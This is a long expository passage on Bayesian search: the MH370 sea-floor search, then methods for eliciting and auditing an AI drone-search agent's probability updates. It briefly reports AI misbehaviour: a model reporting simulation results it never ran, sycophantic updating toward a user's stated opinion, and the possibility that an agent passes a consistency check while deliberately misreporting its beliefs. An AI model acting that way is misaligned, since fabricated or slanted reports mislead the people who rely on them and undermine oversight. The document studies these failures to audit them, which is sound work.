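ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reports that the company had sent its main search equipment to other jobs, and that the cabinet extended its contract to 30 June 2027 so that it could finish the search. The search resumed on 6 December 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) says it will run intermittently for 60 days in total.

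### What an empty search could mean

There are three main explanations for why the search that ended in 2017 failed. The ships may have passed over the wreck and missed it, the wreck may lie just beyond the edge of the search area, or one of the model's assumptions may be false and the wreck may be far away.

The review said that the ships had searched the area to a confidence of more than 95%. If this means a probability of detection of 0.95, and if we invent some starting probabilities, the update looks like this:

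| Where the wreck is | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the area | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Just outside it | 0.12 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Far away, because an assumption is false | 0.08 | 1 | 0.33 |

An agent that assigned zero probability to the searched area after this result would have lowered its estimate too much, because with these figures there is still a one in six chance that the wreck is there.

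The empty search also can't help an agent choose between the last two rows. Ships would be certain to find nothing in either case, so the odds between the two rows stay at 3 to 2.

The sonar search may have missed the wreck. The searchers required sonar that could detect an object of 1 by 1 by 2 metres, roughly the size of one of the aircraft's engines. They tested every system on five targets in 650 metres of water, but parts of the search area were up to 6,000 metres deep. The towed sonar covered about 97% of the sea floor in the search area. Most of the gaps were where ridges blocked the sonar's view, where the crew had to raise the towed vehicle to clear a ridge, or where the rock could disguise wreckage. An underwater vehicle that could work in rougher terrain searched some of the difficult ground.

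The wreckage of Air France 447 covered about 600 by 200 metres, and a field that size offers many chances of detection. But those chances aren't independent, because one steep valley could hide all the pieces. Searchers could test this explanation by scanning the gaps from another angle, and by placing test objects in deep, rough terrain to see how often the sonar analysts notice them. If both tests went well, the 0.05 in the table should fall.

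The review narrowed the search to within 25 nautical miles of the arc. The flaps did not appear to have been set for a controlled landing on water, and simulations also pointed to a crash near the arc. The review also relied on a new analysis of the last two satellite messages, whose frequency readings Davey and colleagues had set aside as unreliable. Together these are decent evidence against a long glide, but if any of them is wrong, the wreck could lie farther out. Searching out to 100 nautical miles would cover four times as much sea floor for the same length of arc. Further debris could help decide whether that is worth paying for, since damage can show how fast and at what angle an aircraft hit the water.

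One of the model's assumptions may be false. The radar track might belong to another aircraft, for example, or the pilots might have flown by hand or at speeds outside the assumed range. Davey and colleagues thought these unlikely, and said that a mistaken radar track would make their map invalid. To expose such an error, investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the same assumption. The drift study supports the review's choice of latitude, but it is only partly independent because the oceanographers considered only crash sites on or near the seventh arc. If the arc were wrong, they would still have picked the best place along it.

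The wreck's location would do much to explain why the search failed. A wreck in one of the sonar gaps would show that the search had missed it, and one 60 nautical miles from the arc would suggest that the descent model was wrong. A wreck close to the arc but at an unexpected latitude would suggest that the assumed speeds or autopilot modes were wrong, although investigators might need the flight recorders to tell which.

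### Whether the failure refutes the map

Defenders of the method can reply that one failure doesn't refute a probability map. The figures in the table give the search a 76% chance of success, so it would fail about one time in four even if every figure was right. Finding the wreck outside the search area wouldn't prove the map wrong either, because the map gives that outcome a 20% chance. Davey and colleagues said from the start that they were mapping the most probable flights, not every possible one.

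This reply is correct about a single search, but the failure is still informative. Finding nothing was about four times as probable if the wreck was outside the area as it was on the map as a whole, so doubt about the model should grow accordingly. The reply also doesn't show that the map was good. Nobody can score the map until someone finds the wreck, so MH370 can't support or discredit the method the way a solved case could.

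Each empty search also makes the reply less convincing, by an amount that depends on the probability the analysts gave that area beforehand. If they revise the map after every failure and never publish those probabilities, they can explain any number of failures as bad luck. *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* (Edwards, 2026) notes that the ministry's latest announcement gave no coordinates. *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) quotes a statement that describes the target as the area with the highest probability of locating the aircraft, but doesn't put a number on it. Another empty search should count heavily against the current analysis if that probability is 60%, but should be expected if it is 6%.

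## Putting the agent's beliefs into numbers

A search plan that targets the most probable area is hard to judge afterwards if nobody recorded its probability. The same problem arises when an agent reports only that the hiker is "very likely" by the lake. To compare the agent's update with the checking model's, a planner needs the agent's probabilities from just before and just after it learned of the hat. Elicitation is any procedure that produces these numbers.

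A planner can ask the agent for a probability, read the probabilities the language model computes for each possible answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the agent gives each answer, or infer a probability from the agent's choices. These methods can give different numbers for the same agent at the same moment, and some of the methods affect what the agent does next.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

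The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model and can cover the whole map in one answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions on six models: asking for a probability once, asking for it five times with some randomness in the answers, and asking the model to predict how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true. It compared each model's final probability with the one implied by the other probabilities the model had stated. The typical gap between the two was about 31 percentage points for both kinds of direct question and 43 points for the predicted count, so models seem to be worse at predicting their own answers than at stating a probability directly.

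*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) lists some faults to look for in reported probabilities, such as answers that jump to 0 or 100% and answers that stay on a round number when new evidence arrives. Rounding distorts the odds most near the ends of the scale. If an agent rounds to the nearest 5%, its "95%" could stand for anything from 92.5% to 97.5%, or odds from about 12 to 1 to 39 to 1. An answer of 100% is worse still, because no finite likelihood ratio can raise a lower probability to certainty.

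Token probabilities avoid the rounding. A language model computes a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The planner can ask a multiple-choice question, with A for the trail and B for the shore, and read off the probabilities of the letters. Models tend to give higher probabilities to some positions in a list, whatever the options are. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks each question several times, moving every option through every position to cancel the bias. For four areas, that takes four requests.

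Companies that sell access to their models don't always reveal token probabilities. Reading beliefs from these probabilities also suits older models better than current ones. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities of the answer letters mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written, so they will often be close to 0 or 1 even if the reasoning expressed a lot of doubt. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) relied on token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* but say it is unclear whether they accurately represent the beliefs that matter for a model's actions.

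### Counting repeated answers

Another way is to ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, did this in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. They asked GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis was true and estimated its belief as

probability = (1 + number of "true" answers) ÷ (2 + number of answers)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1. But if the model answers "true" half the time, the share of "true" answers in a sample of only 30 can be off by 18 percentage points in either direction by chance. An agent that names the forest 1% of the time has a 74% chance of not naming it at all in 30 answers.

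In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues warned that counting can also overstate a belief, because a model with a moderate belief of 75% will lean towards "true" in every round. The count overstates the belief only if the model says "true" more than 75% of the time, but their settings made that likely. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and any temperature below 1 makes a model choose its more likely answers even more often. If the token for "true" has a probability of 0.75, the model will choose it about 83% of the time at that temperature.

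They now offer the model five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and score them from 0 to 1. They also let it answer "cannot comment", which separates a model that has no evidence from one whose evidence is evenly balanced. This is an improvement for a search because an agent that knows nothing about the ridge should react more strongly to a new clue there than one that has weighed a dozen conflicting reports. But the general weakness remains that someone who sees only samples can't easily tell a change in a model's belief from random variation in the sampling, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out.

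### Working backwards from choices

The planner can also offer the agent a choice of sweeps instead of asking about its beliefs. If the agent only wants to find the hiker and prefers a sweep of the shore with a probability of detection of 0.4 to a sweep of the forest with 0.8, it must think the shore at least twice as probable as the forest. The planner can then lower the shore sweep's probability of detection until the agent switches to the forest. An agent that agreed with the checking model after the hat (0.746 for the shore and 0.124 for the forest) would switch at about 0.13.

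This inference fails if the agent has another goal. For example, the agent may avoid the forest because trees could damage the drones, and the planner would wrongly infer that the agent assigns the forest a low probability.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. They described patients to a model and asked for the probability that each had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then adding the model's decision to that probability can't improve a prediction of the true diagnosis.

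In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision contained information that the model's stated probabilities left out. The effect was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model. All three were released in 2025. Yamin and colleagues also note that a sophisticated agent could pass the test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

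For a drone search, stated probabilities are the practical way to measure the agent's beliefs, and its orders are the best check on those probabilities. If the two imply different beliefs, the planner should worry more about the orders, since they determine where the drones go.

### When the question changes the answer

Asking about a belief can change it. In one experiment, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models for likelihoods either before or after asking for the prior and posterior. GPT-4o's median posterior was 100% with one order and 95% with the other. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated medical consultations, where a model became less cautious and more convinced when it had to make a diagnosis and then justify belief in one. A drone agent that has to explain why the hiker is at the lake could likewise become more confident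 that the hiker is there without seeing new evidence.

Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model's probabilities more consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of future events and checked them against three rules. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, and the probabilities of a full set of alternatives should add up to 1. When the questions came in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios in nearly every test. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B (2026).

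This shows that the models can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers, but not that they held consistent beliefs before anyone asked. An agent that has just written 40% for the shore can easily choose numbers for the other areas to fit. Asking in separate conversations prevents this, but the answers may then not belong to any single set of beliefs. Atwell et al. and Imran et al. both obtained priors, likelihoods and posteriors from separate requests, so part of the error they measured may be inconsistency between requests rather than bad updating.

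A planner can avoid much of the trouble by questioning copies of the agent. A language-model agent's memory is usually the text of its conversation so far. The planner can duplicate that text, add a question to the copy, record the answer and delete the copy, so the agent directing the drones never sees the question.

The planner can test whether questioning the agent directly would do harm by using a control from research on people. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes this control as comparing the measured condition with one that differs only in the act of measuring. The planner would run some simulated searches with questions and some without, then check whether the agent's orders differ.

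### A protocol

For the hiker, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Ask a copy of the agent where the hiker might be, without showing it a list. Then fix the hypotheses as the trail, the shore, the forest, the ridge and "somewhere else", and use the same wording from then on.
2. Just before each new piece of evidence, ask a copy for the probability of every hypothesis in one answer. Ask a new copy again just after the agent has seen the evidence.
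3. Ask for the likelihoods separately, using copies from before the evidence arrived. For example, ask how probable it is that a drone would photograph a red hat on the shore if the hiker were in the forest. An agent that already knows about the hat may exaggerate how predictable it was.
4. Repeat the run with the evidence in a different order.
5. Ask each question at least five times, changing the order of the areas, and record the spread of answers as well as the average.

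With five hypotheses, a single clue requires two maps and five likelihoods. Asking for each five times takes 35 requests, or 70 if the evidence is also presented in a second order. This is a small effort compared with sending drones to the wrong valley. The spread in step 5 measures how much the agent's answers vary when a question is repeated. It doesn't measure how unsure the agent is, since an agent that answers 50% every time is very unsure but has a spread of zero.

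An invented agent might give these average answers:

| | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hat | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the hat | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After the hat | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the first two rows and dividing by the total gives 0.92 for the shore, so this agent's 0.93 is almost exactly what its own assumptions imply, though it is far above the checking model's 0.746. Without the likelihoods, the planner would know only that the agent and the checking model disagree, and might wrongly conclude that the agent can't apply Bayes' rule.

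Step 4 can reveal an error without any checking model. If the hiker is stationary, the same evidence should produce the same final map whatever order the agent reads it in. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models could reach different conclusions when the same observations came in a different order, whereas a standard statistical model always ended in the same state. If the hiker may be moving, the planner should change only the order in which the agent reads the reports and keep each report's original timestamp.

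*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the effect of order by moving one strong piece of evidence through an otherwise identical text. The unit is the deciban, and adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. In the checking model, the hat favours the shore over the forest by 7.8 decibans. If an agent gives the hat 12 decibans when it comes first and 5 when it comes last, the order alone changes the final odds by a factor of five.

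### How far beliefs move

The same unit of measurement, a change in the odds, lets researchers compare updates across subjects that have nothing to do with search. Imran and colleagues used text about everyday topics. In one case, a speaker says that they prefer reading social observers, and the question is whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. For each pair of hypotheses A and B, they calculated:

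expected update = log(P(evidence given A) ÷ P(evidence given B))

observed update = log(odds of A against B after the evidence) − log(odds before)

All the probabilities came from the language model being tested. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 cases, between the model's actual updates and the updates Bayes' theorem implies. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 (2024), and larger models generally scored higher. Even the best models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

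A correlation can't show whether the updates were the right size. If every update were half as large as it should be, the correlation would still be 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also reported the slope, which was below 0.5 for every model in their main comparison. With the best slope, 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3. They don't know why the slopes are so low. Noise in the measured likelihoods could be part of the reason, because random error in the expected update flattens the slope even if the model updates correctly. They tested only base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

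Samanta and colleagues found that some models update too little and others too much. They tested seven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, mostly from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 coin flips, one at a time, and read its probability of heads on the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability after h heads in n flips is (1 + h) ÷ (2 + n). The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%, even for a coin that came up heads three times in four. The right correction depends on the model and the task, so a planner can't fix an agent's updates by multiplying them all by a fixed factor.

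In poker, a belief update can be too large and still have little to do with the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (ICLR 2026), Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama 3.1 70B's (2024) beliefs about an opponent's cards with a Bayesian calculation that took account of the opponent's actions. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17%, while the calculation gave them 66%. Weak hands are common, so the model was neglecting the base rate.

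The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. Its beliefs shifted by roughly the same amount whether an action revealed a lot or almost nothing. This is worse than consistent overreaction, because shrinking every update wouldn't fix it. The reference answer depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays, so the 66% is less certain than the coin-flip formula. But a different assumption probably wouldn't raise the correlation from 0.06 to a good level.

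### Good inferences, bad predictions

An agent can draw the right conclusion about a hidden cause and then fail to use it. In another test, Samanta and colleagues showed models 50 film ratings by one person. The person belonged to one of four types with different tastes, and the model had to identify the type and predict the person's rating of another film. The table gives the average distance between each model's probabilities and the Bayesian answer, where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap.

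| | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of person | 61 | 45 | 61 | 47 |
| Rating of the new film | 28 | 53 | 37 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the person and worse at predicting the rating. Overconfidence may explain this, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one rating will be far from a Bayesian answer that spreads it over several. The models were given only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. This put the models at a slight disadvantage, but it can't easily explain why the larger ones did worse.

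Some models made better predictions when told to assume the type they had judged most likely, but the improvement was not reliable. In the hiker search, an agent might correctly infer that the hiker has probably lost his way and still send the drones along the trail. A planner who asks the agent only about the scenarios would miss this, so under the protocol the planner asks about places.

### Ignored priors and other people's opinions

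Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a model that seems to ignore its prior. GPT-4o (2024) gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 statements supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it, its probability fell to 0.51. When they combined the earlier and new answers with their own formula, they got 0.74, which they treat as the proper posterior.

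GPT-4o may well have ignored its prior, but this example is weak evidence of that because it covers only one hypothesis and has no agreed likelihoods. If the statements on the two sides are equally strong and independent, their likelihood ratios cancel out and Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.96. The formula gives 0.74 because it pools 30 answers from before the evidence with 30 from after, which amounts to averaging 0.96 and 0.51. But someone might expect a true hypothesis about health to attract far more support than contradiction, which would make an even split strong evidence against it, and even 0.51 could then be too high. The correct answer depends on how the statements came to be included, which the experiment doesn't specify.

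A planner could make the same mistake with an agent's answers. If the agent's old map and a map based only on the hat both favor the shore, averaging them would understate how much the hat matters. Two independent reasons to believe something should make it more probable than either does alone.

Opinions are harder to handle than physical evidence such as a hat, because they can also create pressure to agree. If the hiker's sister says that he's at the lake, a sensible agent should somewhat raise its probability that he's there. Atwell and colleagues separated the two effects by attributing the same opinion either to the user ("I believe") or to a third person with a common first name. They asked how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture.

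Models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model (2024), changing the speaker to the user multiplied the odds by about 3.2. The factor was only about 1.08 for GPT-4o mini (2024) and about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025). When a model had moved too little, the extra shift sometimes brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, but only by accident.

In a real search, a larger update isn't always wrong, because the user may know more than a stranger. The sister, for example, knows her brother's habits. But the prompts in these tests gave the models no such reason to trust the user. A planner can run the same test by attributing the remark about the lake to the sister, to another relative and to the operator who types the instructions. If the agent updates more on the operator's opinion than on the relatives', it is probably being sycophantic.

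### When the arithmetic is right

Most of the models that made these errors date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Many also had to answer immediately, and the results of Filbry and colleagues suggest that reasoning first makes a very large difference, at least when the problem includes every number needed to solve it.

The artificial proteins show this clearly. In one case, four proteins started out equally probable, and a single measurement left two serious candidates. The correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, so it treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 29 as if the ratio were less than 2. With reasoning, the same model got the exact answer. On these problems, the reasoning models stayed close to the correct posterior through all six measurements. Their few errors came from arithmetic slips or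 from running out of space before the final division.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough when the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one. The table shows its answers after two measurements.

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
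| Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, the model described a simulation and reported results as if it had run it. A planner who read only the explanation could easily believe the 0.847, but checking the log for a program and its output would show whether the simulation ran. When Filbry and colleagues forbade simulation, the model used rough approximations and gave zero to two proteins that should have received 42% between them. With access to code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its answers differed from the correct ones by little more than sampling noise.

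The agent in a drone search can usually run code, and the hiker's map needs only multiplication and division. A current reasoning model that is given the checking model's prior and likelihoods should easily reach 0.746 for the shore. But that result would be weak evidence of how it would handle the hat without being given those numbers. Nobody can give an agent the true rules for where hikers drop their hats, whereas Filbry and colleagues could give the models the rules behind their evidence.

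### What remains to check

Two agents can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree widely about the shore because they assume different background rates for red hats. Testing their arithmetic would find no errors, so the planner has to look at their assumptions.

The invented agent in the protocol gave the hat a likelihood of 0.02 if the hiker is in the forest, so it can't believe that a stranger's red hat would be on the shore more than one time in 50. A few flights over the shore on ordinary days could count against that claim. Records of where hikers turn up could also count against the agent's prior of 0.40 for the shore. The planner would have much less to investigate if the agent reported only its posterior of 0.93.

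Omitted hypotheses are the hardest fault to find because the remaining probabilities can still add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on twenty questions, where the model had to identify an animal and kept its own changing list of candidates. The Bayesian reference covered only the animals on that list, so a model could match it perfectly even if it had left out the right animal. The omission showed up only in a separate score, the probability the model gave to the true answer. A search manager can't calculate that score until the search is over.

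The protocol starts with an open question because an agent that has been given a list of four areas is likely to divide its probability among them and never mention that the hiker might have reached a road and accepted a lift home. If the agent mentions the lift before seeing the list, the planner should add that possibility to both maps, because the checking model left it out too.

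## Comparing the two updates and finding the source of a gap

If both maps leave out the same hypothesis, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Most disagreements, though, show up as a gap between the agent's posterior and the checking model's. To audit an update, the planner measures the gap, works out which assumption or error produced it, and checks whether a doubtful number in the checking model could account for it.

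Suppose a different agent from the one in the protocol had exactly the same map as the checking model just before the hat turned up. To keep the arithmetic short, neither map includes "somewhere else".

| | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the hat | 0.118 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.147 |
| Checking model, after the hat | 0.080 | 0.746 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| Agent, after the hat | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

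The two updates matched until the hat, so the gap must come from how each handled the hat, not from the scenarios or the trail sweep.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the likelihood ratio that each party's update implies:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the evidence ÷ odds before it

Starting from odds of 0.58 for the shore, the agent updated to 32.3, an increase by a factor of about 56, while the checking model updated to 2.94, a factor of about 5.1.

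This measure combines the other three areas, so it depends on how the remaining probability is spread among them. With the same likelihoods, the hat would have had a ratio of 3.9 before the trail sweep. The sweep raised it to 5.1 by moving probability away from the trail, because the hat would be less surprising if he were on the trail than if he were in the forest or on the ridge.

Comparing two areas at a time avoids this problem. The ratio for the shore against the forest is 6 for the checking model and 97 for the agent. The ratio for the forest against the ridge should be 1, because the checking model makes the hat equally probable in both cases. The forest started out 2.5 times as probable as the ridge and should have stayed that way, but the agent made them equal. The agent seems to have chosen the shore and given every other area a token 1%.

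To compare reactions to clues of different strengths, the planner can divide one party's step in log-odds by the other's:

ratio of steps = log(agent's likelihood ratio) ÷ log(checking model's likelihood ratio)

The ratio of the agent's update to the Bayesian model's is 4.02 ÷ 1.62, or about 2.5. A ratio of 1 means that both moved equally far in the same direction, a ratio between 0 and 1 means that the agent moved less, and a negative ratio means that it moved the other way. Near certainty, small differences in the agent's stated probability change the ratio a lot. If the agent had said 0.99 instead of 0.97, the ratio would be 3.2. If its answers to repeated questions ranged from 0.95 to 0.98, the ratio would range from 2.2 to 2.7, so noise of that size wouldn't change the finding that the agent moved much further than the Bayesian model.

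Some researchers divide the changes in probability instead. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions about the latitudes of cities. For the hat, that method gives 0.60 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.6. A ratio of 2.5 from one study and 1.6 from another may therefore describe the same behaviour.

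The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole maps. If p is the checking model's probability for an area and q is the agent's, then:

divergence = sum over all areas of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The four terms are 0.165 for the trail, −0.196 for the shore, 0.314 for the forest and 0.080 for the ridge. They add up to about 0.36 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model's probabilities were the true frequencies, the agent's logarithmic score would be lower than the model's by this amount on average.

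Swapping p and q gives only 0.19. Filbry and colleagues also measured from the reference to the language model, because that direction penalises a model more for discarding a hypothesis that is still plausible than for keeping one that has been ruled out. It suits a search too, where abandoning the right area is usually worse than continuing to search a wrong one.

The divergence becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to an area where the search model's probability is above zero. Filbry and colleagues replaced such zeros with one in a million. If the agent had given the forest 0 and the shore 0.98, this rule would make the divergence 1.50, but replacing the zero with one in a thousand would make it 0.64. Anyone comparing agents therefore has to use the same replacement for all of them.

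The divergence also doesn't show the direction of the error. It would also be 0.36 for an agent that lowered the shore's probability from 0.368 to 0.33 after seeing the hat and spread the remaining probability in the model's proportions. The planner should therefore always report the signed step with the divergence.

*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) defines a distance that measures the worst disagreement rather than the average. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two parties' probabilities minus the logarithm of the smallest. For the two maps the distance is 2.8, so the parties' odds on any question about where the hiker is differ by a factor of at most 16. The distance doesn't account for how much an area matters, so a disagreement about a very improbable area can dominate it.

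### Putting the agent's numbers through Bayes' rule

None of these measures explains why the agent reached 0.97. To find out, the planner applies Bayes' rule to the agent's own prior and its likelihoods from the elicitation protocol, then compares the result with the posterior the agent stated. The table shows two sets of likelihoods that an agent with a posterior of 0.97 might have given.

| Likelihood of the hat | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge | Shore by Bayes' rule |
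|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.746 |
| Consistent agent | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.970 |
| Inconsistent agent | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.855 |

The consistent agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its assumptions differ from the checking model's. The planner can now check whether nine in ten hikers at a lake do leave their hats on the shore, rather than keep looking for a reasoning error.

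The inconsistent agent's stated odds are 11 times the checking model's. A factor of 2 arises because the agent assigns the hat twice the probability that the checking model does if the hiker is at the shore. Nothing the agent stated accounts for the remaining factor of 5.5, and its assumptions support a probability of only 0.855.

The planner needs to know how large such differences usually are before calling an agent incoherent. When Atwell and colleagues ran this test with a single direct question for each probability, the typical difference ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, an older and smaller model. The inconsistent agent's 12 points is smaller than any of these. Stronger models do much better when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues ran a version of the test using the game of twenty questions and built the reference from each model's own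 likelihoods. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A gap in a current agent is therefore more likely to come from its assumptions than from its arithmetic, and 12 points of incoherence would be worth investigating.

An agent can also pass this test too easily if it assigns likelihoods of zero. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, the posteriors of GPT-4o and a Claude model were close to those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. But in another part of that work, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Bayes' rule then gives certainty whatever the prior, so a model that answers 100% looks perfectly consistent. An agent that gives the hat zero likelihood everywhere except the shore would pass in the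 same way, so the planner should check any zeros before trusting a pass.

Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio seems to work badly, though it would save several questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried this in a forecasting system and got ratios that were too large and often favoured the wrong side. Scoring the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better.

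A stated posterior that fails the test can still be better than the calculated one. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that language models' informal updates often led to better results on a task than exact Bayesian updates from the models' own beliefs. They concluded that the models' explicit assumptions about the world were wrong. Similarly, an agent might react sensibly to a hat but estimate poorly how often hikers lose hats. The planner therefore shouldn't just replace the inconsistent agent's 0.97 with 0.855, because the failure shows only that the agent's stated reasons don't support its conclusion, not which of the two should change.

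### Swapping one input at a time

For the consistent agent, the planner can find which assumption matters by putting the agent's inputs into the checking model one at a time. Replacing only the shore likelihood of 0.30 with the agent's 0.90 raises the result from 0.746 to 0.898. Replacing only the likelihoods for the other three areas raises it to 0.916. Replacing all four raises it to 0.970.

It is better to measure these effects in odds, because their sizes then don't depend on the order of the swaps. Swapping the shore's likelihood triples the odds, and swapping the other three together multiplies them by 3.7. In probabilities, the shore's likelihood appears to add 15 percentage points if the planner swaps it first and only 5 if the planner swaps it last.

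The two swaps lead to different investigations. The 0.90 is an opinion about what hikers do with their hats, and better evidence for it may be hard to find. The low figures for the forest and the ridge depend on a background rate of at most 1%, which flights over the shore can test.

Priors can be swapped too. The agent in the protocol started with a slightly different map and ended at 0.93. Putting only its prior into the checking model gives the shore 0.774, and putting in only its likelihoods gives 0.909, so nearly all of that gap comes from the likelihoods it assigned to the hat. In other tasks the prior matters more. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors in predicting biased coins came mainly from bad priors. Their updates were broadly correct, though someone who compared only the final probabilities could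 have blamed the updates.

A swap can also separate an agent's beliefs from its use of them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights by inferring a user's preferences from earlier choices. Qiu and colleagues had trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B (2024) on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the flights the user actually preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each copy's beliefs from its internal activity, then had the ideal assistant use those beliefs to choose a flight.

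| Training | Agreement with the ideal assistant | Agreement when the assistant uses the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| User's true choices | 69% | 78% |

Better decision-making barely helped the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations, so most of its remaining errors came from its beliefs, or from the difficulty of reading them. The other copy had useful beliefs that it didn't fully use. This method needs access to the model's internals. Without it, a planner could do something similar by calculating the best sweep from the agent's stated map and comparing it with the sweep the agent ordered.

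### Usual causes

When the agent's likelihoods are missing or don't explain its posterior, the planner can add common mistakes to the checking model and see which one produces a map similar to the agent's.

| Change to the checking model | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.746 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| Count the hat twice | 0.033 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Count the hat three times | 0.012 | 0.982 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
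| Ignore the empty trail sweep | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Treat all areas as equally likely before the hat | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Ignore the background rate | 0.060 | 0.940 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a fact: the hiker's name is in the hat | 0.054 | 0.850 | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| Agent's map | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(The row for the name uses the corrected likelihood of 0.02 for the forest and the ridge.)

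The gap can't come from ignoring the sweep or the prior, because either mistake would have put the shore's probability below 0.746. Counting the hat two or three times comes closest. An agent could do this if several drones photographed the hat, or if it reread its own note that the hiker was probably at the lake and took the note as further evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found an effect of the second kind. Gemma 3 12B (2025) was on average 21 percentage points too confident in its earlier answer when it could see that answer, despite having received no new information, but its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

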